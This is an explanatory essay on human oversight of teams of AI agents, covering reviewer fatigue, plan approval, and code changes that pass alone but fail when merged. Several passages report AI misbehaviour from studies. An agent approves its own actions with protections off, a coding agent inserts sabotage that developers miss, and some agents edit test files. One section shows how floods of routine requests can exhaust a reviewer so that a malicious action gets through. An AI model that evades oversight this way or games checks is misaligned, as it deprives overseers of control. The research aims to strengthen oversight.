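Agents are also working for longer between checks. Pinkston's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI Agents Run 45 Minutes Autonomously as Trust Builds* (2026) reports that the longest-running Claude Code sessions went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic argues that making people approve everything would add friction without necessarily improving safety, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

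### A model of a reviewer with limited capacity

Requiring a person to approve every request could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) shows how with a simulation in which a guard decides which requests reach a human reviewer, who gets worse at reviewing as requests accumulate.

The guard gives every proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model scores the rest. The guard automatically allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the others to the reviewer, so a lower threshold gives the reviewer more to read.

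Turan first looked for the best threshold without considering fatigue. He set a penalty of 50 for automatically allowing an action that should have been blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for sending the reviewer a safe action. The policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything, because the guard was so unreliable on hard cases that it could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly all the safe ones too.

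He then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far, and C, the number the reviewer can handle before tiring:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of a correct decision falls by two percentage points with each request, to 80% at the 35th, 50% at the 50th, and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

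Turan ran this on 125 actions he had labelled himself, 83 of which were dangerous. He chose many of them to be difficult, such as a disguised deletion command. A dangerous action could get through if the guard allowed it or the tired reviewer approved it.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
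|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, the reviewer stopped more harmful actions when the guard withheld about a third of the requests. The full set of requests was past oversight saturation, the point beyond which sending a reviewer more requests lowers the number of harmful actions they catch.

No human reviewers took part. The risk scores came from running a language model, but Turan chose the fatigue formula without fitting it to data, and he acknowledges that the result follows from it. The three "reviewers" he used to test whether people would agree about risk were a language model playing different characters. The cautious character called 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe, which suggests that the right threshold depends on whose judgement it should reflect.

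The formula overestimates the reviewer's performance early in a session, when Anthropic's real testers already missed most dangerous commands. It underestimates performance later on, because Turan's reviewer never recovers with a break. The table supports the idea that saturation can happen, but 64% is not a sound target.

The order of the requests also matters, because in this model a request can only harm the review of those that come after it. If the guard could put all 83 dangerous actions first, only about 37% of them would get through at a capacity of 25, even if the reviewer then had to read all the safe ones. That compares with 42% at Turan's best threshold. No guard can sort that well, and requests arrive throughout the day, but moving the riskiest waiting request to the top of the queue is easy and doesn't hide anything from the reviewer.

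### Routine requests as camouflage

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. With a low threshold, the guard escalates 88% of routine actions. If the attacker sends 50 of them, about 44 reach the reviewer, 19 more than the reviewer's capacity of 25. The reviewer then has roughly a 40% chance of approving the malicious action. With a higher threshold, the guard escalates only 26% of routine actions, and the attacker has to send about 100 before the reviewer starts to tire. By 250, the reviewer is as exhausted as under the low threshold.

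With enough agents, harmless requests from some can use up the attention a reviewer needs to catch a dangerous request from another, even without an attacker. If ten agents each propose ten routine actions, the reviewer has a hundred to check. By Turan's formula, the reviewer would then have a 20% chance of catching the next dangerous request under the low threshold, compared with about 98% under the higher one.

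### An example in which more review catches less

Suppose ten agents make 400 requests a day, 20 of which are harmful, and one person reviews the requests the filter sends her. All the numbers here are invented, including the rate at which she tires.

| Requests she sees | Harmful ones among them | Her catch rate | Harmful requests she refuses | Harmful requests she never sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
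| 20 | 10 | 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 60 | 15 | 80% | 12 | 5 |
| 150 | 18 | 50% | 9 | 2 |
| 400 | 20 | 30% | 6 | 0 |

The reviewer does best when the filter sends her 60 requests. If it sends her all 400, she sees five more harmful requests but refuses six fewer, because she is now approving most of what she reads.

Reviewing all 400 requests instead of 60 would increase the number of harmful ones she sees by a third, from 15 to 20, but tiredness could lower the share she catches. To still refuse at least 12, she would have to catch at least 60% of them, a quarter less than her original 80%. If her catch rate fell by less than that, or if the filter missed more of the harmful requests, reviewing everything would be the better choice.

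This means a company can't find the right number of requests by measuring fatigue alone. It also has to know what the filter misses.

### What the reviewer never sees

In the best row of the table, five harmful requests take effect without human review. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake could refuse only the 15 that reached her.

Counting harmful actions also treats them all as equally harmful. Refusing 12 instead of 6 is a clear improvement if every mistake does about the same damage, but it may be a worse result if one of the five unseen requests wipes the customer database. A sensible filter would therefore escalate some kinds of action whatever their score, especially irreversible ones. This takes up some of the reviewer's capacity, so the list of such actions has to be short.

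A filter's mistakes also tend to repeat. If it mistakes one kind of disguised command for a routine one, it will probably do so every time, and nobody will discover the error from the requests it escalates. An attacker who finds the gap doesn't need to flood the reviewer. Turan's higher threshold protects better against flooding, but it also lets more actions through with no check beyond the guard's.

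The company could send the reviewer a small random sample of what the filter allowed. In the example, the filter allows 340 requests a day, including five harmful ones, so a daily sample of 20 would contain a harmful request about once every three and a half days. This would prevent little harm directly, but over a few months it would give a rough estimate of how much the filter misses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to track how well people oversee AI agents inside the leading labs. The number of harmful actions that nobody reviewed would be a useful measure to include.

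Filtering is riskiest when the harm comes from a combination of actions. A filter like Turan's scores each action separately, and he doesn't address groups of agents that are safe individually but dangerous together, which he leaves for future work. The street party's three purchases would each get a low score and go ahead automatically. The organiser would be less tired, but she would learn of the purchases only after the money was spent. If every request had gone to her, she could have added them up, though she might have been too tired or busy to do so.

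## Approving a plan before the agents start

The street-party organiser could answer one request instead of dozens if her agents showed her their whole plan before they began. She would be fresh when she read it, and she would see all three purchases before any money left the account. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so they evidently read some of them. But experiments suggest that people are poor at telling a sound plan from one that only looks sound, even when the plan covers a single agent.

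### How an agent team gets its plan approved

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source research prototype from Microsoft. An agent called the Orchestrator leads a team, with one agent for browsing the web, one for writing code and one for handling files. The user types in a task, and the Orchestrator asks a question if the task is unclear. It then writes a plan as a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the assigned agent. If the user wants a spreadsheet of recent papers, for example, the browsing agent finds the papers and the coding agent puts them in a file.

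The user can edit the steps, ask for a different plan or accept this one, and the agents start work only after the user accepts. As they work, the Orchestrator keeps checking whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still fits. If the plan no longer fits, the Orchestrator writes a new one and asks the user to approve that too.

Accepting a plan doesn't approve every action in it. Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling down a page never does. A click could open a menu or pay a bill, so a language model determines which clicks need approval.

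The user can also run several tasks at once, each with its own session and plan. A red dot shows which sessions are waiting for an answer. But the plans stay separate, so a user who accepts three of them has approved a joint plan without seeing it. Even within one session, the plan is a single sequence of steps, because its format can't show two agents working in parallel.

### Simulated users and real ones

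Mozannar and colleagues first tested Magentic-UI with a language model playing the user. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly on its own, 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, and 51.9% with a simulated user that had a human-written plan for each question.

In that last test, the agents asked for help on only 10% of the questions. But the simulated user also gave the final answer on 18%, because the agents hadn't produced one, so part of the improvement came from those answers. The result supports the idea that someone who knows how to do a task can improve an agent's plan, but it doesn't show that someone without that knowledge would notice a bad one.

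The twelve real users already knew something about agents. In hour-long sessions, each ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They gave the system a usability score of about 75 out of 100. Many edited the plans before starting, usually to add their own preferences.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 16 of the 31 attempts at these tasks that ran to the end gave a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 on the aquarium passes. In six of those 10, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. A plan to look up two prices and compare them is sensible, but the person approving it can't tell from the plan that one of the prices will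 be missing. Nobody did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the errors may have had little to do with running three at once.

Approval did seem to help with security. Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks, such as web pages with instructions meant to hijack the agent, and none worked against the default protections, which include approval of risky actions and new plans. With the protections off, the researchers could get an agent to log in to Magentic-UI's own web page and approve its own actions, so an approval step does little good if agents can give the approval themselves.

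### When the plan looks right and is wrong

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan approval with 248 people recruited online. In a simulation, each person worked through six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card, with an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three had flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the others had to accept them as written. Some people in each group could step in while the assistant carried out the plan.

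He and colleagues asked everyone whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome. Between 79% and 97% of the people who couldn't edit the plans trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and group. On average, they trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so you couldn't tell from their trust which plans were sound.

The clearest failure came in a currency task, where the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan described both transactions in detail but put them under one main step. The assistant turned each main step into a single action, so it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. This plan failed every time for the people who couldn't edit it, yet more than 80% of them trusted it.

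The participants have some excuse. The tutorial explained the one-action-per-step rule, but anyone who forgot it would have seen nothing wrong with the plan. The flawed credit card plan also worked about three quarters of the time, so trusting it wasn't always a mistake.

Letting people edit the plans did not clearly raise success overall. Across all six tasks, the four groups succeeded between 47% and 56% of the time. On the currency task, success rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. On an alarm-setting task, where the original plan was correct, it fell from around 92% to around 78% because some people made the plan worse. Editing also made the work more demanding and left people less confident. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

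Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring, a bias that could contribute to this. People are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before making their own. Before opening the plan, a reviewer could try to counter this bias by writing down the budget, the deadline and anything that must not happen.

GPT-3.5 is outdated, and current agents would probably avoid the currency mistake. But better plans may also be more convincing when they are wrong.

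### Supervising several coding agents

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant test with several agents in *ParallelPilot*. They first interviewed 14 researchers and developers who often ran several coding agents at once, most commonly three. Eleven divided the work so that the agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One had found that reconciling overlapping work in the same codebase took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

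Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans such work. The user pastes in a set of tickets, which are short descriptions of changes to make, and a language model compares them with the code. It draws a graph that shows which tasks are independent, which would change the same file and which need another task's output. It also proposes an order for the tasks and which agent should do each one, and the user can edit this plan before launching the agents. A dashboard then shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer.

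Sixteen of the company's research and engineering staff tried the tool. Each spent up to 20 minutes on one small project with it and up to 20 minutes on another without it. Each project had six tickets, including two that changed the same file and two where one depended on the other.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
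| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Understood how tasks depended on each other (1 to 7) | 3.44 | 5.50 |
| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

People worked 63% faster with the tool, but the differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in control. Some of the speed gain may also have come from advice, since participants watched a video about managing parallel agents before using the tool. Six of the eight people who used the tool first said they later applied what they had learned when working without it, particularly by asking which tasks shared files. Knowing to ask that question may account for a good part of the benefit.

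The study doesn't show whether people are good at spotting clashes, because the model found them. Participants also didn't have to review code or merge the agents' changes. Some felt the overview made them less careful. One was "less likely to ask follow-up questions" and inspect the work closely, and another worried about giving up control.

Confidence in a review is also a poor sign that it was adequate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing coding agents. They were about equally confident on every task, though they found defects much more often on some than on others. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Similarly, someone approving five plans could study each one closely and never compare the two that conflict.

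None of these studies measured how often people notice that individually acceptable plans would cause harm when combined, and there seems to be no published figure. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or relies on controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks. Even an artificial study would help. Researchers could give people sets of plans, hide a conflict in some of the sets, and compare how often people notice it when the plans are shown as separate lists or in a joint display.

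### What a joint plan has to show

Suppose the party organiser has 60 names on a guest list and gets these plans from three agents.

| Agent | Plan |
|---|---|
| Catering | Monday: count the names on the guest list and order a meal for each, with no refunds |
| Neighbours | Tuesday: get the contact list for the next street. Wednesday: add its 25 residents to the guest list |
| Invitations | Wednesday: write the invitation. Thursday: email it to everyone on the guest list |

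Each plan makes sense, and no two agents are doing the same job. The next table sorts the steps by what they share, the guest list.

| Day | Agent | Use of the guest list |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Catering | Reads 60 names and orders 60 meals, with no refunds |
| Wednesday | Neighbours | Adds 25 names, making 85 |
| Thursday | Invitations | Emails all 85 people |

The organiser can now easily see that she is about to invite 85 people and order meals for 60. She can fix this by moving the meal order to Thursday, without any agent having to drop a step. She might have spotted the problem anyway in three short plans, but with ten agents and five steps each, she would have to notice that three of the 50 steps mention the same list.

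To produce the second table, the agents could declare what each step reads and changes, or a model could work it out, as in ParallelPilot. Either way, the display won't show a clash if a step's use of the list is left out.

The order of the steps matters as much as the shared list. If the neighbours agent had added its names on Sunday, the same three plans would have been harmless. A joint plan should therefore show when each agent uses a shared item and which steps must wait for other steps.

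The plan should also mark the steps that nobody can undo. Magentic-UI requests approval for such actions just before the agent takes them, but a request on Monday to order 60 meals looks fine if it leaves out the 25 names due on Wednesday. If the plan marked that step, the organiser would know to compare it with the others before anything starts.

For the budget and other shared limits, the display needs a running total that includes earlier approvals and spending.

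Plans also change after approval. Three of the twelve people who tried Magentic-UI wanted it to show more clearly what had changed when it revised a plan. Otherwise, a reviewer must reread the whole plan or, more likely, will approve the new version without rereading it. The display should show each changed step alongside the other steps that use the same things. Suppose the invitations agent asks to send its emails on Tuesday instead of Thursday. Neighbours who join the list on Wednesday would then never hear about the party, and a reviewer who saw only the changed line could easily miss this.

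All of this is extra work for the display's designer. A commander who picks a prepared tactic for a robot swarm can rely on someone having worked out in advance how the robots' actions fit together, but the organiser's agents write new plans every time.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the hall holds 80 people. The table of guest-list steps doesn't include this limit because none of the agents' plans did, so the organiser could correct the meals and still invite 85 people. Every summary leaves something out, and a neat one can make the reviewer less inclined to look further.

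Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary on twelve people, who had to judge whether an agent's finished answer was correct. When the answer was wrong, they recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised process most.

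The researchers then built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions, and tested it with twelve participants. The participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

These people were checking one agent's finished work, so the results may not carry over to joint plans. The results are still a reason to organise the display around what the plan has to achieve, such as feeding every guest and fitting them in the hall, instead of showing a diagram of the steps. Listing each agent's assumptions would also help. If the catering agent's plan had included the line "assumes the guest list is final", the organiser would probably have caught the mistake without a second table. Each line of a summary should also link to the full step behind it, so the reviewer can look further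 if they want to.

### When the agents depart from the plan

A good plan can still produce a bad result. In the study by He and colleagues, the assistant failed in 235 of the 717 cases where participants had a high-quality plan, about a third. On a trip-planning task, the original plan was correct, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that broke the user's instructions. It succeeded at most 6% of the time when people couldn't step in and about 22% when they could.

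Mozannar and colleagues found a similar problem with newer models. Their agents often did more in a step than its description covered. An agent could also change its approach within a step without going back to the Orchestrator. The user gets a new plan to approve only if the Orchestrator decides that the old one no longer fits, so the system that the user is supposed to check also decides when to ask for approval.

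People don't reliably notice such departures on their own. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose using separate software to check what agents do. A written specification lists the agents, tools and data sources, what the agents may do, and the points where a person must decide. The software compares the agents' actions with the specification and keeps a record, so the limits don't depend on the agents restraining themselves. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of the main parts.

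Software like this could stop an agent from opening a file it has no permission to use. But it could stop the catering agent from ordering too early only if the specification required the order to wait. An approved joint plan could supply such rules, for example "no meal order before Thursday" and "no more than 100 pounds in total". The software would then enforce the limits the organiser had approved, so she wouldn't have to watch every step.

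Another advantage of limits over a list of steps is that they can cover agents added after approval. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) studies Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, three coding agents that can divide a long task among sub-agents as they go. Nobody can compare the sub-agents' plans at the start, because the sub-agents don't exist yet. But a rule about the guest list can apply to any agent that later tries to use the list, and the software can ask the organiser again if a new agent tries to do something the rule doesn't allow.

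## Coding agents whose changes work alone and fail together

The combined effect of agents' work is easier to measure in software than in most other work, because researchers can combine two agents' code, run it and see what breaks. Many software teams also require a person to approve each change before it takes effect.

A program is a set of text files, and its team keeps one official version of them. An agent edits its own copy, perhaps adding thirty lines to one file and deleting two from another, and these edits together are called a code change. To get the change into the official version, the agent opens a pull request, which shows the edits to a reviewer and usually starts automatic tests. If the reviewer approves, Git can merge the change by applying the same edits to the official version.

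Other agents may have changed the official version in the meantime, or have their own pull requests waiting. Git can usually combine changes that edit different lines. If two agents rewrite the same line differently, or one edits a file that the other deletes, Git reports a textual conflict and stops the merge until someone decides what the file should contain.

In a semantic conflict, Git merges both changes without warning, but the combined program behaves wrongly. Git compares only lines of text, so it cannot detect the conflict.

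### A price that stays at 100

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which two agents work on a program that looks up prices in a database. Neither agent sees the other's work.

The first agent speeds up price lookups by adding a cache. When someone first asks for a price, the program fetches it from the database and saves a copy in the cache for later lookups. The copy would be wrong once the price changed, so the agent also edits the existing update function to delete the copy when it changes the price.

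The second agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing them straight to the database. This is correct in the version of the program the agent started from, which has no cache. The table shows what happens after the merge.

| Step | Price in the database | Price in the cache | Price the program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone looks up the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The bulk update lowers the price | 80 | 100 | |
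| Someone looks up the price again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

Both changes pass their tests, and Git merges them without a conflict. But the first change caches prices, so anything that updates a price must now also clear the cached copy, and the second change, a bulk price update, doesn't do that. The problem isn't visible in either change alone, so a reviewer could study each one carefully and approve both. A line or two in the bulk update would fix it, so she doesn't have to refuse either change, but she does have to know about the problem.

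### Counting failures that appear only in combination

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to measure this. They run the same tests on the program with the first change, with the second change and with both. Then they count the tests that pass with each change alone but fail with both. If F₁ and F₂ are the sets of tests that fail with each change alone, and F₁₂ is the set that fails with both, the count is

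Δ = |F₁₂ \ (F₁ ∪ F₂)|

which is the number of tests in F₁₂ that are in neither F₁ nor F₂. A run shows interference if Δ is above zero. Several failing tests can come from one mistake, so whether there was any interference is easier to interpret than the size of Δ.

The researchers at first overestimated the interference between changes. They tested each change alone on only its own task's tests, but tested the combination on both tasks' tests. If one change broke the other task's feature by itself, the failure showed up only after the merge and looked like interference. Some agents had also edited the test files. When the researchers discarded those edits and ran the same tests every time, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared.

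The realistic tasks came from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Each pair of tasks came from two merged pull requests that edited at least one file in common. Rejecting pairs that conflicted textually or had no usable shared starting point left 417. Agents then redid both tasks in each pair without seeing each other's work. Only one of 834 runs showed interference.

The researchers also built tasks in which a clash was likely. They chose 12 of Django's helper functions, which are small pieces of code that other code relies on, and wrote a script that changed each one in three ways: renaming it, making it require an extra input, or changing the form of its output. Meanwhile, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a new feature that used the helper. In one task, the helper was `phone2numeric`, which turns the letters in a phone number into digits. GPT-5.5 wrote a function that removed spaces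 and hyphens and then called `phone2numeric`, but the script had renamed the helper, so the merged program stopped with an error.

On these tasks, 105 of 108 runs (97%) showed interference. When the researchers repeated the runs and gave GPT-5.5 a short message describing exactly what the other change had done, 89 of 108 (82%) succeeded. Many of the remaining failures involved the extra input. GPT-5.5 sometimes edited the helper itself, which caused a textual conflict.

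### Why the two rates are so far apart

The Django pairs came from work that people had already reviewed and merged, so the developers had a chance to make the changes compatible. In one pair, the first pull request changed a function's inputs, and the second added code that called that function. The two changes worked together because the first had only added to what the function accepted.

The constructed tasks have the opposite bias. The script broke every existing use of a helper that the agent had to use, so an agent unaware of the change could hardly avoid failing. The 97% shows that passing tests and a clean merge give little protection against this kind of clash, but it doesn't measure how often agents run into one.

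The real frequency could be close to either figure or between them. Measuring it would require records of agents' parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it. Even the low rate, one failure in 834 pairs, could matter for a large team of agents. A hundred changes form 4,950 pairs, and at that rate about six would clash. This is only an illustration, because every pair in the study edited a common file and most pairs in a large project wouldn't.

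Both rates also leave out failures that no test detects. Suppose the tests for the bulk update read the new prices directly from the database. They would still pass after the merge, even though customers saw the old prices. To catch the mistake, a test would have to look up a price, run the bulk update and look up the price again, and neither agent had a reason to write that test.

### How often agents' changes overlap

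*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in 2,807 public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another pull request by an agent. Reviewers therefore often have several agents' changes to the same program to consider at once, although the agents weren't necessarily working simultaneously, because a pull request can stay open for weeks after the agent has finished.

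The researchers then repeated the merge for 716 overlapping pairs. When both pull requests came from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, 119 of 601 pairs (19.8%) had a textual conflict. When they came from different products, 48 of 115 (41.7%) did.

Subramanian, Xu and Karthik later withdrew their interpretation of this result as a reason not to mix products. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares the two kinds of pair within the same 60 projects and finds rates of 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Pairs from different products also made up only 0.5% of the overlaps.

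A larger dataset, *AGENTICFLICT*, counts conflicts between an agent's change and the official version of the program. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) simulated merges for 107,026 agent pull requests and found textual conflicts in 29,609 of them (27.67%). The rate was about 10% for changes of around two lines and nearly 30% for changes of around 25 lines. It levelled off at about a third for larger changes, so splitting a 200-line change in half probably wouldn't help much.

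The dataset contains only unmerged pull requests, which made up about 15% of the collection it came from. Conflicts can keep a pull request from being merged, so 27.67% is probably higher than the conflict rate for agents' changes in general.

Neither study looked for semantic conflicts. Textual conflicts cost reviewers time, but they can't slip past unnoticed, because Git stops the merge.

### Which combinations to check first

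In a sample of 715 pairs of pull requests, Subramanian and colleagues found that 79 of the 167 textual conflicts (47.3%) were between pull requests with no edited file in common. The shortcut of checking only pairs that edit the same file would miss these conflicts.

These conflicts arise because agents often start from versions of different ages. A pull request lists the files its agent edited, but Git compares everything that has changed since the last version the two copies share, including other people's edits. The researchers managed to rebuild both changes on that shared version for 48 of the 79 pairs, and none of those 48 still conflicted. Starting all the agents from the same recent version should therefore prevent many of these conflicts.

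A reviewer who checks only for shared files can also miss duplicated work. Among 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, 79.6% had no edited file in common. In these pairs, two agents may have done the same job in different places.

Subramanian and colleagues also trained models to rank pairs by risk, using information about each copy's history. Checking the third of pairs ranked riskiest found 81% to 83% of the textual conflicts. But Git's own check takes a median of 0.02 seconds, so they recommend running it on every pair. At that speed, checking all 4,950 pairs among a hundred changes would take less than two minutes.

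Tests are much slower. If a project's tests take ten minutes, running them on 4,950 pairs takes 825 hours of computer time, so a good ranking of the pairs would be valuable. But the models were trained on textual conflicts, and the researchers haven't tested whether they can identify semantic ones. The pair containing the cache and the bulk update could easily rank near the bottom.

### Whether it helps if the agents communicate

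The message in the STALE experiment was ideal because it was accurate and complete, described a finished change, and arrived before the agent wrote anything. Agents working at the same time have to write their own messages while their plans are still changing.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents two features to add to the same program. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both features working in only about 25% of tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent that did both. Letting the agents exchange messages reduced textual conflicts but didn't significantly improve success. The agents used the messages to agree on who would edit which lines, which didn't ensure that they agreed on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed which values their code should use.

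On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If features succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual results were clearly worse, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

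Those models are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of task in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In contradictory tasks, both agents have to change the same code, and their changes clash unless someone combines them thoughtfully. For example, one agent makes a list's sorting ignore capitalization and the other lets users reverse the order. In complementary tasks, the agents write two pieces of code that have to fit together, such as a lookup function and the code that uses its result. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

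| Arrangement | Contradictory tasks | Complementary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | 62% | 86% |
| The second agent starts after the first finishes | 54% | 77% |
| Both work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Both work at once and know another agent exists | 26% | 60% |
| Both work at once and can exchange messages | 20% | 63% |
| Both work at once and are told to agree on changes as they go | 22% | 71% |
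| Both work at once, exchange messages and know each other's full task | 56% | 83% |

The agents usually discussed the right part of the code, but they mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work. As a result, about a third of messages went unread, and only 21% to 23% reached the recipient before its first edit. This helps explain why the STALE message worked so much better. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes another approach, in which a separate program watches which files each agent changes and alerts any other agents affected, so the alerts don't depend on agents remembering to announce their work.

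Agents that took turns did much better than agents that exchanged messages, and they used about as much computing as two agents that ignored each other. But on contradictory tasks, the second agent overwrote much of the first one's work in 23% of handovers, so a reviewer should check what the second change deletes as well as what it adds.

Working in turn also takes longer, but parallel work may not produce better code. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) had agents build whole programs. Letting an agent delegate to parallel subagents raised the test pass rate by only one to five percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

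Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that require coordination, so their failure rates, like the 97% in STALE, don't show how often agents clash in ordinary work. When two contradictory changes each worked alone but failed together, Git almost always reported a conflict. But in more than half of the failures on complementary tasks, the changes merged cleanly, and a reviewer is likely to miss those failures.

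### What it means to approve one change at a time

When a reviewer approves a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub, GitHub records the lines the change added and deleted at that moment. If she approves the bulk update on Monday and someone merges the cache on Tuesday, the bulk update becomes wrong even though nobody has edited it since she approved it.

Teams can choose how much GitHub protects them from this. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a "loose" setting, which lets a team merge a change that passed its tests on an older version of the program, though the tests may fail after the merge. A "strict" setting requires the change to include the latest official version first, so the bulk update would have to pass its tests with the cache in place. This catches the mistake only if a test looks up a price before and after a bulk update.

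The reviewer is more likely to catch these conflicts if she asks each agent to state any new rule that other code has to follow. For example, she could check the rule "anything that changes a price must clear the cache" against every waiting change that touches prices. A rule like this can be more useful than a warning that two changes clash. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents had stored the same student records in incompatible forms, and another agent had to merge the two versions. It passed only 2 of 31 tests when given a correct list of the conflicts, but 30 when given the full specification of what the program should do.

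Handing the whole queue to an AI model doesn't yet solve the problem. In *BulkPR-Bench*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models queues of about 32 pull requests and asked them to choose which to merge and in what order. The researchers had written the changes so that some conflicted, some depended on others and some worked only as a group. The model merged an unsafe combination in 226 of 324 runs (69.8%) and got the whole queue right in only eight.

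The models found between 35% and 58% of the important relationships, but they respected at least 98% of those they found. When given the relationships, they scored 22 to 50 percentage points higher. Most of the difficulty seems to be in discovering which changes affect each other, which would also be the hard part for a person drawing a conflict graph.

STALE tests only pairs of changes. Three changes can fail together even when every pair works, as the street party's three purchases did, and Xia and colleagues leave such failures for future work. Xiong and colleagues built queues that include some relationships among three changes, but they added these deliberately, so the queues don't show how common such failures are. A reviewer can at least run the tests once on all the waiting changes together. That covers groups of every size, although if the tests fail, she won't know which changes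 to refuse.

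## Uber's merge queue, which tests combinations by machine

Since 2018, Uber has used a merge queue called SubmitQueue. Human reviewers first approve each change by itself. The software then tests the approved changes in combination and merges only those that leave the official version of the program working. When a combination fails, it identifies which changes to refuse.

### Hundreds of good changes and a slow app

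Before Uber launched a new version of its rider app, engineers merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each had passed its tests, but together they made the app much slower. Engineers spent several hours finding the few changes responsible and had to block new ones while they searched, and the launch was considerably delayed. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) describes the incident.

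Smaller breakages were routine. During one week before Uber introduced SubmitQueue, the official version of its iPhone code passed all its checks only 52% of the time.

The researchers also measured how often changes clashed in nine months of work on the iPhone and Android apps. They called changes potentially conflicting if they touched the same logical parts of the code. A conflict was real if the earlier changes worked together and the newest one worked alone, but all of them failed when combined. The chance of a real conflict was 5% with two potentially conflicting changes pending and 40% with 16.

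The sixteenth change can clash with any of the 15 before it. If each of those posed an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one clash would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. The observed 40% corresponds to a risk of about 3.3% from each earlier change.

The gap suggests that conflicts cluster. A change to a widely used piece of code may clash with five others at once, which counts as only one failure. The definition may also lower the figure, because it leaves out cases where the 15 earlier changes had already failed together. If conflicts cluster, removing one change can resolve several of them, which helps whoever has to choose. But 40% is still far too high for a company that merges thousands of changes a day.

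### One at a time, or in batches

The simplest remedy is to test each change on top of everything already merged, one after another. This catches clashes among any number of changes, as long as a test can detect them. But if each test run takes 30 minutes, the queue handles only 48 changes a day. With a thousand changes in the queue, the last one waits over 20 days.

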